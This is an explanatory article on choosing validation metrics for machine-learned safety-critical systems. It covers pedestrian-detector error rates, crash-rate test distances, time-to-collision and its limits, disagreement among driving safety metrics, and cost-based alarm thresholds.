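# Choosing validation metrics for learned safety-critical systems

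## What a validation metric is and what it decides

A validation metric is a rule that turns a system's recorded or simulated behaviour into a score or verdict on its fitness for use. The share of pedestrians that a car's camera software detects in a set of test images is a validation metric, and so is the smallest distance between two aircraft in a simulated encounter. Engineers and regulators apply such metrics to safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, because they have to decide whether to trust a system without waiting for an accident to show that it is unsafe.

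Machine learning has made choosing a metric harder, because a machine-learned system, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians, learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Somebody must still choose what to measure and what score is good enough. Too lenient a choice allows unsafe behaviour on the road, while one that is too demanding keeps a safe system off the road or makes it so slow that nobody wants to use it.

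Software engineers distinguish validation from verification. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, illustrates the difference with a function that returns the next calendar date. Verification checks the function against its written description. Validation checks whether the customer needs that function, and a customer who works with the Hebrew calendar does not. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines safety validation for cars, aircraft and other machines that act in the physical world as investigating whether a system satisfies a safety property in the domain where it operates.

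### From behaviour to a score

Part of a validation metric is its operating domain, the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. Standards call this the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard on how to specify one for automated driving. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that drives itself only by day and on dry freeways. A good score in those conditions is not evidence of how the car would perform at night in snow.

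Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, puts the idea into a short formula. Take all the inputs a system could ever meet, keep only those that satisfy the assumptions about the operating domain, and draw a sample *S* from them. Run the system *M* on the sample. An evidence function *E* then returns a value, and the system meets its target when

$$E(S, M) \ge VT$$

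where *VT* is the validation target. In the simplest case *E* is just the share of tests that the system passes. Burton takes *M* to include the software that filters or corrects the network's raw output, so an error that this software catches need not count as a failure.

### Four choices behind one number

Saying that a detector passed involves four choices that people often conflate: the quantity measured, the data it is measured on, the acceptance threshold (the score at which the verdict changes from acceptable to unacceptable), and the decision that follows.

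The right quantity to measure is not always obvious. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of an aircraft emergency braking system whose neural network looks for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The network examines a run of twelve images, and other software confirms the sign once the network has detected it in enough of them. Missing the sign in one image may do no harm, but missing it altogether leaves a distracted crew without a warning. A supplier could honestly quote the miss rate per image or the miss rate per sign, but only the second is close to what an airport cares about. As Kästner's chapter *Safety* explains, safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, and nobody can establish it by analysing the model alone. How to connect model performance to system safety is still an open question, and *What's Really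 Different with AI?* (2025) describes even the system-level metrics for automated driving as a matter of active research.

A metric's value also depends on the data used to compute it. Ideally, according to Burton, testers would weight every input by how often the system will meet it in operation. Nobody can fully describe that distribution for something like city driving, so testers count failures in a sample and weight each case equally. The result then depends on how well the sample represents the conditions in which the system will operate. Kästner describes a cancer-detection model that does well on scans from the hospital where its developers collected their data, but much worse on the same metric at a second hospital with different equipment and patients.

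The acceptance threshold is a separate matter, and Pai complains that the link between safety objectives and the required scores of a learned model is often unclear. His own derivation starts from the consequences of a failure. The pilot remains the main safeguard against entering a restricted area, so the loss of the automatic alert ranks as "minor", and aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour. An analysis of how the parts of the system can fail then leaves a budget of 4 in 10,000 flights for signs that the software misses. Pai assumes two signs in an average four-hour flight, so he halves the budget to 2 in 10,000. That number depends on how the network is used, not on the network itself, and it would have to be much smaller if no pilot were looking out of the window. The National Academies report notes that machine-learning practitioners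 consider an error rate of 5 percent excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, while safety engineers expect some critical subsystems to fail at rates below one in a billion.

The decision that follows can be to select a model, release it, or intervene while it is in use. Selection needs only a ranking, but the highest-ranked model may still be unfit for the road. Release needs an acceptance threshold. It also needs fresh data, because developers who pick a model by its score on one set of images have already tuned it to those images. (Machine-learning practitioners call the data used for picking a model "validation data" and the untouched data "test data", so their use of "validation" differs from the one here.) Intervention is the job of a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system's outputs during use and steps in when one looks hazardous. It must assess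 each case individually and immediately, without access to the right answer.

One quantity can inform several decisions. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. A developer can search simulations for encounters that break the rule, and finding even one is useful because it reveals a previously unknown way of failing. A certifying authority needs the probability that aircraft will break the rule in realistic traffic. The search cannot provide that probability because it is designed to find violations.

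### What is different about a learned system

Much of this is easier in conventional software, because developers can derive the test from a specification. Kästner contrasts a function that computes tax deductions with one that transcribes speech. The tax function's description refers to a section of the tax code, and a single wrong result is a bug. The transcription function is described as returning the words spoken in the recording, which does not specify the right output for a mumbled word or how many wrong words are tolerable. Developers use machine learning where they cannot write such rules down. They therefore ask whether the model's mistakes are few enough, and of an acceptable kind, for its purpose, rather than requiring a correct output for every input.

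Burton says that training data takes the place of a detailed specification. His example is the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". Before testing it, someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the system must still detect, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Changing any of these decisions changes the same detector's score. Whoever chooses the metric for a learned system is therefore also deciding part of its specification, and has no independent document to check that choice against.

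The specification problem can be overstated. Kästner himself points out that full specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts. Engineers can also write an exact rule for the whole vehicle or aircraft, such as the separation rule above, but not for the learned component, because no one can state which arrangements of pixels are a person.

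### One detector and its errors

An invented example shows what the common metrics count. Suppose a car maker tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, of which 500 contain a pedestrian on the road ahead and 9,500 do not. The detector gives every image a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software reports a pedestrian when the score is at least 0.3. This confidence threshold is a setting inside the system and is separate from the acceptance threshold, which applies to the test results. The counts are as follows.

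| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 490 | 380 |
| Detector reports nothing | 10 | 9,120 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. The 10 missed hazards, which are dangerous cases that the detector treats as safe, are called false negatives. The 380 false alarms are called false positives.

- Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports: 490 of 500, or 98 percent.
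- Precision is the share of reports that are right: 490 of 870, or 56 percent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of pedestrian-free images that set off a report: 380 of 9,500, or 4 percent.

The detector passes if the car maker requires a recall of at least 95 percent, but fails on the same images if the requirement is a precision of at least 80 percent. It passes again if the requirement is a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. Precision and the false-alarm rate both depend on the same 380 false alarms, but they compare them with different totals. Because most of the test images show empty road, the false alarms are only 4 percent of those 9,500 images, but they are about 44 percent of the detector's 870 reports.

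A metric's name is a poor guide to which total it divides by. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that tests driving software among simulated pedestrians, has a "False Positive Braking Rate", the share of braking events in which no pedestrian was crossing. Despite its name, this corresponds to one minus precision, with braking events in place of reports, and not to the false-alarm rate. If the invented car braked at every report, it would score 44 percent.

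Plain accuracy, the share of all images the detector gets right, is worse than either. It is 96 percent here, but a broken detector that never reports anything would reach 95 percent. Kästner gives a more extreme example from cancer screening, where perhaps one patient in 2,000 has the disease. A program that always outputs "no cancer" would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time but miss every patient who has it.

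The car maker can change the balance of errors without retraining anything, by moving the confidence threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Missed hazards | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 380 | 98% | 56% | 4.0% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 95 | 94% | 83% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 19 | 80% | 95% | 0.2% |

None of the three thresholds meets both requirements. One just below 0.6 might, but the car maker would have to confirm that on new images. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the precision-recall curve. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate gives the ROC curve. As the threshold rises, recall and the false-alarm rate can only fall or stay level. Precision usually rises, but it falls when a small increase in the threshold removes correct reports and no false ones.

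Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it so that they don't have to choose a setting. Kästner finds this of limited use in practice because the area includes parts of the curve that no one could accept. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) instead fixes one setting. It compares six detectors for a device that warns visually impaired or distracted pedestrians of obstacles, and measures the recall of each at a confidence of 0.25. This keeps the comparison simple but gives only one point on each curve. The ranking might change at another setting, since confidence scores from different models may not be comparable.

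The choice of data also affects the figures in the table. On roads where pedestrians are a tenth as common, 50 images in 10,000 contain one. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, the detector, still set at 0.3, finds 49 of the 50 and raises 398 false alarms, so its precision drops from 56 percent to 11 percent. A precision requirement must therefore specify the mix of scenes.

Each cell of the table also combines errors that have different consequences on the road. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that detecting the same pedestrian twice is less of a problem for an automated car than detecting nonexistent pedestrians scattered across the scene, yet both are false positives in a simple count.

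### Lax and strict metrics

A metric can be wrong about a system or a manoeuvre, just as a detector can be wrong about an image. A metric is lax if, together with its acceptance threshold, it passes much unsafe behaviour, and strict if it rejects much safe behaviour. In the example, a requirement of 98 percent accuracy would be lax, since it passes the detector at a setting of 0.9, where it misses one pedestrian in five. A requirement of 99.9 percent recall allows no misses among 500 pedestrians. That would be strict if the ten people the detector misses at 0.3 were all far beyond braking distance, but reasonable if they were directly in front of the vehicle. The percentage alone doesn't show whether a metric is lax or strict, because that depends on how the metric relates to actual harm, which requires evidence from outside the metric. Published safety metrics often disagree about the same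 behaviour.

A lax metric can expose people to harm that a better test would have prevented, while an overly strict one can delay a system, reduce its service, or prevent its deployment. Burton expects that for many applications developers will find no convincing safety argument unless they narrow the situations in which the system operates or accept that it will be available less of the time. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a measure of this loss, "Availability Cost", as the performance that a system gives up because of its monitor. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* makes high recall the primary objective but adds that precision strongly influences how the car operates in complex surroundings.

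The National Academies report describes the same tension for society. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people will accept in a given setting. Setting it too high harms safety, and setting it too low harms innovation. Strictness can also reduce safety. *Safety* considers a sidewalk delivery robot that still has rare accidents, but far fewer than human operators cause. If a metric rejects the robot because of those accidents, humans keep making the deliveries and more accidents happen.

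## Why no single safety metric fits a learned system

The most direct way to judge a driving system is to count how often it crashes. Accident rates measure harm itself, so evaluators do not need a theory about which behaviour is dangerous. But serious accidents are rare, so it takes a very long time to record enough of them for a reliable rate.

### How many miles an accident rate needs

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis to estimate the size of the problem. The city's 13,437 medallion taxis each drove about 70,000 miles a year, or 941 million miles in total. In 2015 they had seven critical crashes (those that killed or seriously injured someone), or one per 134 million miles.

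Suppose a company wants to show that its automated taxi has critical crashes no more often than this. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of driving *t* miles without one is

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

For 95 percent confidence, the company needs a distance that a taxi with the New York crash rate would complete without a critical crash only 5 percent of the time. Setting *R(t)* to 0.05 gives a distance of about 3/*λ*, and with *λ* at one critical crash per 134 million miles, that is 401 million miles. The distance is 123 million miles for 60 percent confidence and 617 million for 99 percent. The whole New York fleet would drive 401 million miles in about five months, but a test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 70,000 miles a year, would need 57 years.

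These distances assume that no critical crash happens during the test. After one crash, the same statistics require about 636 million miles in total. Many taxis that are safe enough would also fail the test. A taxi that exactly matches the New York rate has a 5 percent chance of covering 401 million miles without a critical crash. A taxi that is twice as safe has only a 22 percent chance, and one that is ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

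The target is also uncertain because it is based on only seven crashes. If the taxis had been in four critical crashes that year, the required distance would be about 705 million miles, and with ten it would be about 282 million.

Koopman and Wagner call their test distances optimistic because the calculation assumes that the test driving is representative of real use and that faults are random and independent. Faults in a learned system can easily be correlated, since every car in the fleet runs the same neural network and many cars may make the same error in fog at the same time.

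Test miles driven by one version of the software are evidence about a new version only if the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to a conventional program affects, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about systems that keep learning while in use. They write in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* that somebody must either reassess such systems after each change or guarantee that the learning process is safe. If each update requires a new test, a company that updates its software every few months would never finish a test that takes decades.

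Counting milder accidents would make validation faster, but the records are worse. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), police reports miss 30 to 40 percent of minor or non-injury crashes. Even SHRP2, a large American study that recorded everyday driving, captured only one or two thousand crashes over millions of miles, most of them minor.

A simulator can generate any number of miles, but those miles have to include the right dangers. Li and colleagues object that simulators nearly always vary physical conditions independently of one another, so combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility seldom occur at a realistic frequency. Developers also tend to report the total distance simulated, which does not show how many such combinations the simulator produced.

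### Time to collision

Traffic engineers responded to the shortage of crashes long ago by measuring near misses. A surrogate safety measure is a quantity that stands in for rare accidents and that engineers can calculate from ordinary driving. The best known is time to collision, which dates from 1972. For one vehicle following another, it is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

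$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

If a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) is 20 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second, the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The time to collision is therefore 2 seconds, assuming neither driver changes speed or direction.

Drivers usually react, though, and a time to collision of 2 seconds does not show how hard it would be to avoid the crash. If the vehicle in front keeps its speed, the follower must decelerate at a rate equal to the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. The table applies this formula to three situations that all have a time to collision of 2 seconds.

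| Gap | Closing speed | Braking needed at once | Braking needed after a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

A car creeping forward in a queue needs only light braking. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a driver who hesitates for a second must brake harder than most cars can on a dry road, and a collision would be far more violent.

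Time to collision can also be infinite in a dangerous situation. If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, one five metres behind the other, their closing speed is zero, so the formula predicts no collision. If the leader brakes hard, the follower has little more than a second before impact.

Li and colleagues conclude that values of roughly 1.0 to 2.5 seconds do not correspond clearly to collision risk. Many events below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers have no agreed threshold for danger until the value is very low. The correlation between near-miss counts and crash counts varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design. Li and colleagues therefore accept surrogate measures for ranking events by severity but not for estimating the absolute risk of a crash. Their paper promotes a research programme to fill this gap, so they have some reason to stress the weakness,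 but the arithmetic in the table also supports their conclusion.

One attempt to close the gap uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how often very rare events happen from the most extreme ones on record. Researchers fit a curve to the closest near misses and extend it to the point of collision. The estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape beyond the data, which Li and colleagues point out is hard to check.

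### How far driving metrics disagree

Even if no surrogate measure gives the absolute risk, the choice between them would matter less if they ranked situations in roughly the same order. Singh, Weng and colleagues tested whether they do in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. They collected 33 driving metrics published between 1967 and 2022. Many have adjustable settings, such as the reaction time or a car's maximum braking, so the team ended up with as many as 51 variants.

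Of the 33 metrics, 22 predict what will happen next from an assumption about how both vehicles will behave. Time to collision assumes that they hold their speed. Safe-distance rules assume that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. Another nine transform the recorded data without predicting anything, for example into collisions per mile or the time gap between vehicles. Only two use statistical inference to estimate how safe the car would be in situations outside the data.

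Singh and colleagues applied the metrics to two very different datasets. HighD contains the paths of cars and trucks on German motorways and includes no collisions. VICE comes from test-track trials in which researchers deliberately brought vehicles close to crashing. It covers seven cars, six of them commercially available models with driver-assistance systems. The team drew 1,366 incidents from VICE, 117 of which ended in a collision.

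The metrics produce seconds, metres, accelerations and yes-or-no results, which can't be compared directly. Singh and colleagues compared orderings instead. They took two moments from a recording and checked whether the first was safer than the second, equally safe or riskier under each metric. Two metrics agree on that pair if the answer is the same under both. For yes-or-no metrics, they checked whether the two results for a single moment matched. The agreement index is the share of matches, from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

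Across all the comparisons, the mean agreement was 0.650, with a standard deviation of 0.262. The means for each kind of metric varied widely.

| Output of the metric | Motorway data (HighD) | Test-track data (VICE) |
|---|---|---|
| A number for each moment | 0.516 | 0.663 |
| A yes-or-no verdict for each moment | 0.734 | 0.924 |
| A number for each whole incident | – | 0.666 |

Metrics that score each moment of ordinary motorway driving disagree most. Two random orderings without ties would agree half the time, so a mean agreement of 0.516 is barely better than chance. Agreement between individual pairs of metrics ranges from well below that mean to well above it.

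The metrics agree most in their yes-or-no verdicts on the test-track data. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the many dangerous events in those data, which is plausible, since most metrics ought to detect an imminent crash. The agreement may also arise because the metrics rarely mark a moment as unsafe. If two metrics each mark 5 percent of moments as unsafe, they agree on at least 90 percent of all moments, even if they never mark the same one. Several of the yes-or-no metrics marked only a few percent of the test-track moments as unsafe, so some of the agreement probably comes from uneventful driving.

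Small differences in assumptions can have large effects. Modified time to collision differs from the ordinary version only in assuming that both vehicles keep their current acceleration instead of their current speed. On the motorway data, the agreement between the two is only 0.67. For example, if the car behind the lorry is already braking at 4 metres per second squared, the ordinary time to collision is still 2 seconds. Under the modified version, the car loses its excess speed after closing 12.5 of the 20 metres, so there is no collision.

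Some of the disagreement comes from using a metric outside the conditions it was designed for. One of the 33 metrics is a United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping at speeds below 60 km/h. To apply it to motorway traffic, Singh and colleagues classed every faster vehicle as unsafe if there was another vehicle ahead. The rule's agreement with the other metrics was extremely low, but this shows little about how good it is below 60 km/h.

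A regulator might care more about which car is most dangerous than about single moments. Singh and colleagues compared five of the test-track cars to find out. Car 7 had the highest collision rate, Car 5 spent the largest share of its time below a time to collision of 3 seconds, and one of the two statistical metrics ranked Car 6 as the most dangerous. Still, nearly all the metrics that could separate the cars ranked either Car 5 or Car 7 as the most dangerous. Time to collision was a poor guide to the rest of the order. Car 4 had no collisions but spent 15.3 percent of its time below 3 seconds, almost as much as Car 7 at 16.5 percent. Car 6 had collisions but spent only 5.4 percent of its time below 3 seconds. These results show that time to collision can rank cars misleadingly, but five cars on a test track are too few to show how often this happens.

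Singh and colleagues also varied the metrics' settings. The changes made little difference on the motorway data, because the gap was more than 20 metres in 90.5 percent of the moments and the follower was closing in at more than 2 metres per second in only 10.9 percent. They mattered a great deal on the test-track data. A developer who calibrates a metric on ordinary traffic, the easiest data to collect, may therefore not notice that its settings are wrong for an emergency.

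The comparison covers only one vehicle following another on a straight road. Singh and colleagues chose this situation because all 33 metrics can handle it, so the metrics disagree even in about the simplest traffic possible. The results do not show how the metrics compare at junctions or near pedestrians. The agreement index also does not measure correctness, since two metrics can agree and both be wrong. Singh and colleagues do not recommend a metric, but they criticize researchers' usual way of justifying new ones, which is to show that the numbers look sensible on some data. When established metrics disagree this much, a new one can look sensible compared with some of them and odd compared with others.

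### Matching a metric to its use

A developer still has to choose something. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, propose starting from the intended use and discarding every metric that does not meet its requirements. By criticality they mean the combined risk to everyone involved if a traffic situation continues. Their list of properties to check includes these:

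- Validity is how closely the metric's values follow the actual probability and severity of an accident.
- Reliability usually means that repeated measurements give similar results. Because a computer gives the same result for the same input, Westhofen and colleagues look at whether a slight change in criticality produces only a slight change in the value.
- Sensitivity is another name for recall, here the share of truly critical situations that the metric identifies.
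- Scenario type is the kind of situation in which the metric works, such as following another car or crossing a junction.

Time to collision does well on these criteria when one car follows another. A falling value is a good sign that a collision is getting closer, and an emergency braking system can calculate it quickly enough to use while driving. Engineers can also use the metric to search large motorway recordings for dangerous moments, although Westhofen and colleagues warn that it will miss some and that a thorough search needs several metrics.

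Time to collision often fails at junctions. In its common form, it represents each vehicle as a point and is calculated from when the two points will be in the same place. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, both at 15 metres per second, one 30 metres away and the other 33. The first point reaches the crossing after 2.0 seconds and the second after 2.2, so they never meet and the time to collision is infinite. But when the first car is in the middle of the crossing, the centre of the second is only three metres short of it, and two cars of ordinary length and width would hit each other. The metric therefore counts a crash as a safe passage, which reduces both its validity and its sensitivity.

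Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the vehicles realistic shapes or by predicting several possible paths for each. They can also use a different measure, such as post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the other entering it. In this example there would be no such interval, because the second car would enter before the first had left.

Reliability also depends on the prediction. Westhofen and colleagues illustrate this with time to brake, the time left before braking can no longer prevent a collision. Engineers calculate it from time to collision. If the other vehicle turns very slightly, the predicted collision may disappear, and the value then jumps to infinity even though the situation is hardly any safer.

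Researchers designed many of these metrics to study human drivers, who mostly respond to danger by braking. An automated car might still avoid a collision by steering at the last second, even when it is too late to brake. Time to brake would then raise a false alarm, because it would class a situation as unrecoverable that the car could still handle.

To demonstrate the method, Westhofen and colleagues looked for metrics that could identify critical versions of one manoeuvre, an automated car turning left across oncoming traffic. They began with 43 metrics and discarded those meant for pedestrians, those designed mainly for motorways or car-following, and those that need a predicted collision. This step removed time to collision. Further checks on output and validity reduced the list to 14, including post-encroachment time, the braking required to avoid a collision, and several estimates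 of collision probability. The developer could use one of these or combine several.

The procedure is sensible, but its results depend on the quality of the ratings used. Westhofen and colleagues acknowledge that for many metrics they found no published evidence and relied on expert judgement. They also explain that a metric's sensitivity is hard to state in general because it depends on the threshold and the prediction model, and measuring it requires a set of situations already known to be critical. Only accidents are indisputably critical, and there are too few of them to provide such a set.

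### Does a good score on one test carry over?

The driving metrics above apply to a whole vehicle, but developers also test the neural network inside it. A single score would be enough for the network if networks that did well on one kind of reliability test also did well on the others.

Corso, Karamadian and their Stanford colleagues examined this in a 2023 study. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, funded the study and published a summary of it. The team tested more than 500 image-recognition models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images, and identifying land use from satellite pictures. They measured five properties, which the CSET summary illustrates with a model that recognises tumours.

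- Accuracy on familiar data, such as scans from the same type of machine that produced the training images.
- Accuracy on somewhat different data, such as scans from another hospital.
- Detection of inputs that are too unfamiliar to judge, such as a new type of tumour.
- Calibration, or whether the model's stated confidence is right. Among all images that it rates as having less than a 1 percent chance of a tumour, fewer than 1 percent should contain one.
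- Robustness to images that somebody has altered in order to fool the model.

The five scores were largely independent. Most changes to the training improved one score and left the others unchanged. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected performance on somewhat different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Corso and colleagues connect this to underspecification. A modern network has so many adjustable parameters that two networks can get the same score on one test and still behave very differently in other respects.

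CSET concludes that developers may be able to improve the properties one at a time without harming the others, but that properties nobody measures, including performance in the real world, may not improve at all. The main exception was pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a loosely related task and then adapt it to the task at hand. Pre-training raised the average of the five scores by more than 10 percent but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

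Later work on newer models supports the warning, but also finds that some training choices improve most metrics at once. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 image classifiers on nine properties, including accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration and how evenly a model performs across classes. They measured robustness relative to each model's accuracy on normal images, so that a model would not look robust merely because it was accurate. Training on a larger dataset improved nearly all the properties. So did pre-training on unlabelled images and then retraining the whole network, although calibration did not benefit. The Stanford team found similarly broad gains from pre-training.

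Improving one property of a model can harm others. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately manipulated images to the training data, made models harder to fool and better at handling unfamiliar styles of image, but it also significantly reduced their accuracy and made their performance less even across classes. A developer who used it to raise a model's robustness score could therefore make the model worse at its ordinary task.

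How well one score predicts another also depends on how difficult the second test is. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares models trained on both images and text. It measures robustness by a model's performance on the group of images it handles worst, when misleading features accompany the thing it is supposed to recognise. The rank correlation between this score and general accuracy on ImageNet was 0.68 with one misleading feature but only 0.27 with several, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Models within 2 percent of each other on ImageNet differed by more than 55 percent on the harder test.

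An overall score can hide a weakness even when it measures the right property. *GF-Score* (2026) breaks down the robustness scores of 22 image classifiers by class. Classifiers with higher overall robustness tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Certified robustness is the amount of tampering that a model provably withstands. Two of the ImageNet models had zero certified robustness for at least one class, even though their overall scores were positive. A car maker that accepted a detector on its overall score alone could miss that it had no certified robustness for pedestrians.

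## Setting the threshold between missed hazards and false alarms

After choosing a detector and a way to measure it, a developer still has to decide how readily the detector should raise an alarm. Raising the invented pedestrian detector's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut false alarms from 380 to 19 but increased missed pedestrians from 10 to 100. The right threshold depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

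### The cost rule

Suppose a system estimates that there is a hazard with probability *p*, and it must either act, for example by braking, or do nothing. Let *C<sub>FN</sub>* be the cost of a missed hazard and *C<sub>FP</sub>* the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the hazard is real, so its expected cost is *p* times *C<sub>FN</sub>*. Acting is a mistake only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times *C<sub>FP</sub>*. Acting is cheaper when

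$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this derivation and credits the rule to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If the two errors are equally bad, the system should act when a hazard is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act at any hazard probability above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. A car following this rule would brake even if it estimated a 99.8 percent chance that the road was clear. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The harm from each error can be measured in money, lost time or the severity of an illness, and only the ratio between the two harms affects the threshold.

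The short formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan's general version subtracts the cost of the correct decision from the cost of each error:

$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

Here *C<sub>TN</sub>* is the cost of correctly doing nothing and *C<sub>TP</sub>* is the cost of correctly acting. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 1,000, but hard braking for a real pedestrian costs 400 because it may injure passengers. Acting on a real hazard then saves only 600, so the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.17 percent.

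Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German dataset on bank loans comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. Correcting the mistake doesn't change the threshold, because the bank should still refuse anyone with a default risk above one in six. But it changes the total costs, so the uncorrected totals would mislead anyone comparing two banks with different customers.

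The rule also assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a decision-maker who sees only a calibrated score can do no better than treat it as the true probability. If the scores are overconfident or otherwise badly calibrated, a threshold calculated from costs no longer guarantees any particular error rate, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes.

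*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that calibration only needs to be good enough that cases scored above the threshold have a risk above it and cases scored below have a risk below it. This is still demanding for safety, because the threshold is often very low. Among 10,000 cases that a system rates at 0.1 percent, a tester should expect only about ten hazards, barely enough to tell 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent.

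A common cause of bad calibration is training data with too many hazards. Developers often include as many dangerous scenes as safe ones so that the network has enough examples of each. Suppose such a network gives a scene a 90 percent probability of being dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1, but only one scene in 10,000 is dangerous on the road. If nothing else differs between the training data and the road, Elkan's correction for base rates reduces the odds to 9 in 9,999, or a probability of 0.09 percent. This is below the threshold of 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent, so the car should not brake. Some systems update their thresholds during operation for similar reasons.

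Developers can also set the threshold without relying on the probabilities, by trying each possible value on held-out data, adding up the errors weighted by severity, and choosing the value with the lowest total. This works as long as the scores rank cases in roughly the right order, which Elkan notes is often true even of methods whose probabilities are far too extreme.

### Comparing two detectors

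Suppose two detectors each examine 1,000,000 cases, 100 of which are hazards. The strict one has a recall of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The lax one has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. They could also be two settings of a single detector.

| | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict detector | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Lax detector | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |

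The strict detector catches 9 more hazards and raises about 9,000 more false alarms, so the two detectors are equally good when a miss is about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. The next table gives the total harm from each detector's errors, counting a false alarm as 1.

| Cost of one miss | Strict detector | Lax detector | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,099 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
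| 1,000 | 10,999 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 19,999 | 101,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the strict detector is slightly worse than having no detector. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the strict detector's errors do a fifth as much total harm as the lax detector's.

Precision can be misleading here because it averages over all of a detector's alarms, including those for hazards that the other detector would have caught anyway. Switching from the lax detector to the strict one adds 9,008 alarms, of which only 9 are real, or about 1 in 1,001. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cost rule sets the threshold for acting at about 0.1 percent, so the extra alarms are only just worth having. The strict detector's overall precision is about 1 percent, ten times that threshold, because it includes the hazards that the lax detector also catches.

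The break-even point also depends on how common hazards are. With 1,000 hazards in the same million cases, the strict detector catches 90 more and still raises about 9,000 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a hazard is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Test data with too many hazards will make the strict detector look better than it is.

### Capping one error

Many organisations are unwilling to state how many false alarms a missed pedestrian is worth. They can instead cap the rate of one error and minimise the other, an approach Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s for testing hypotheses. Only the strict detector meets a cap of 5 percent on missed hazards, and only the lax one meets a cap of 0.5 percent on the false-alarm rate.

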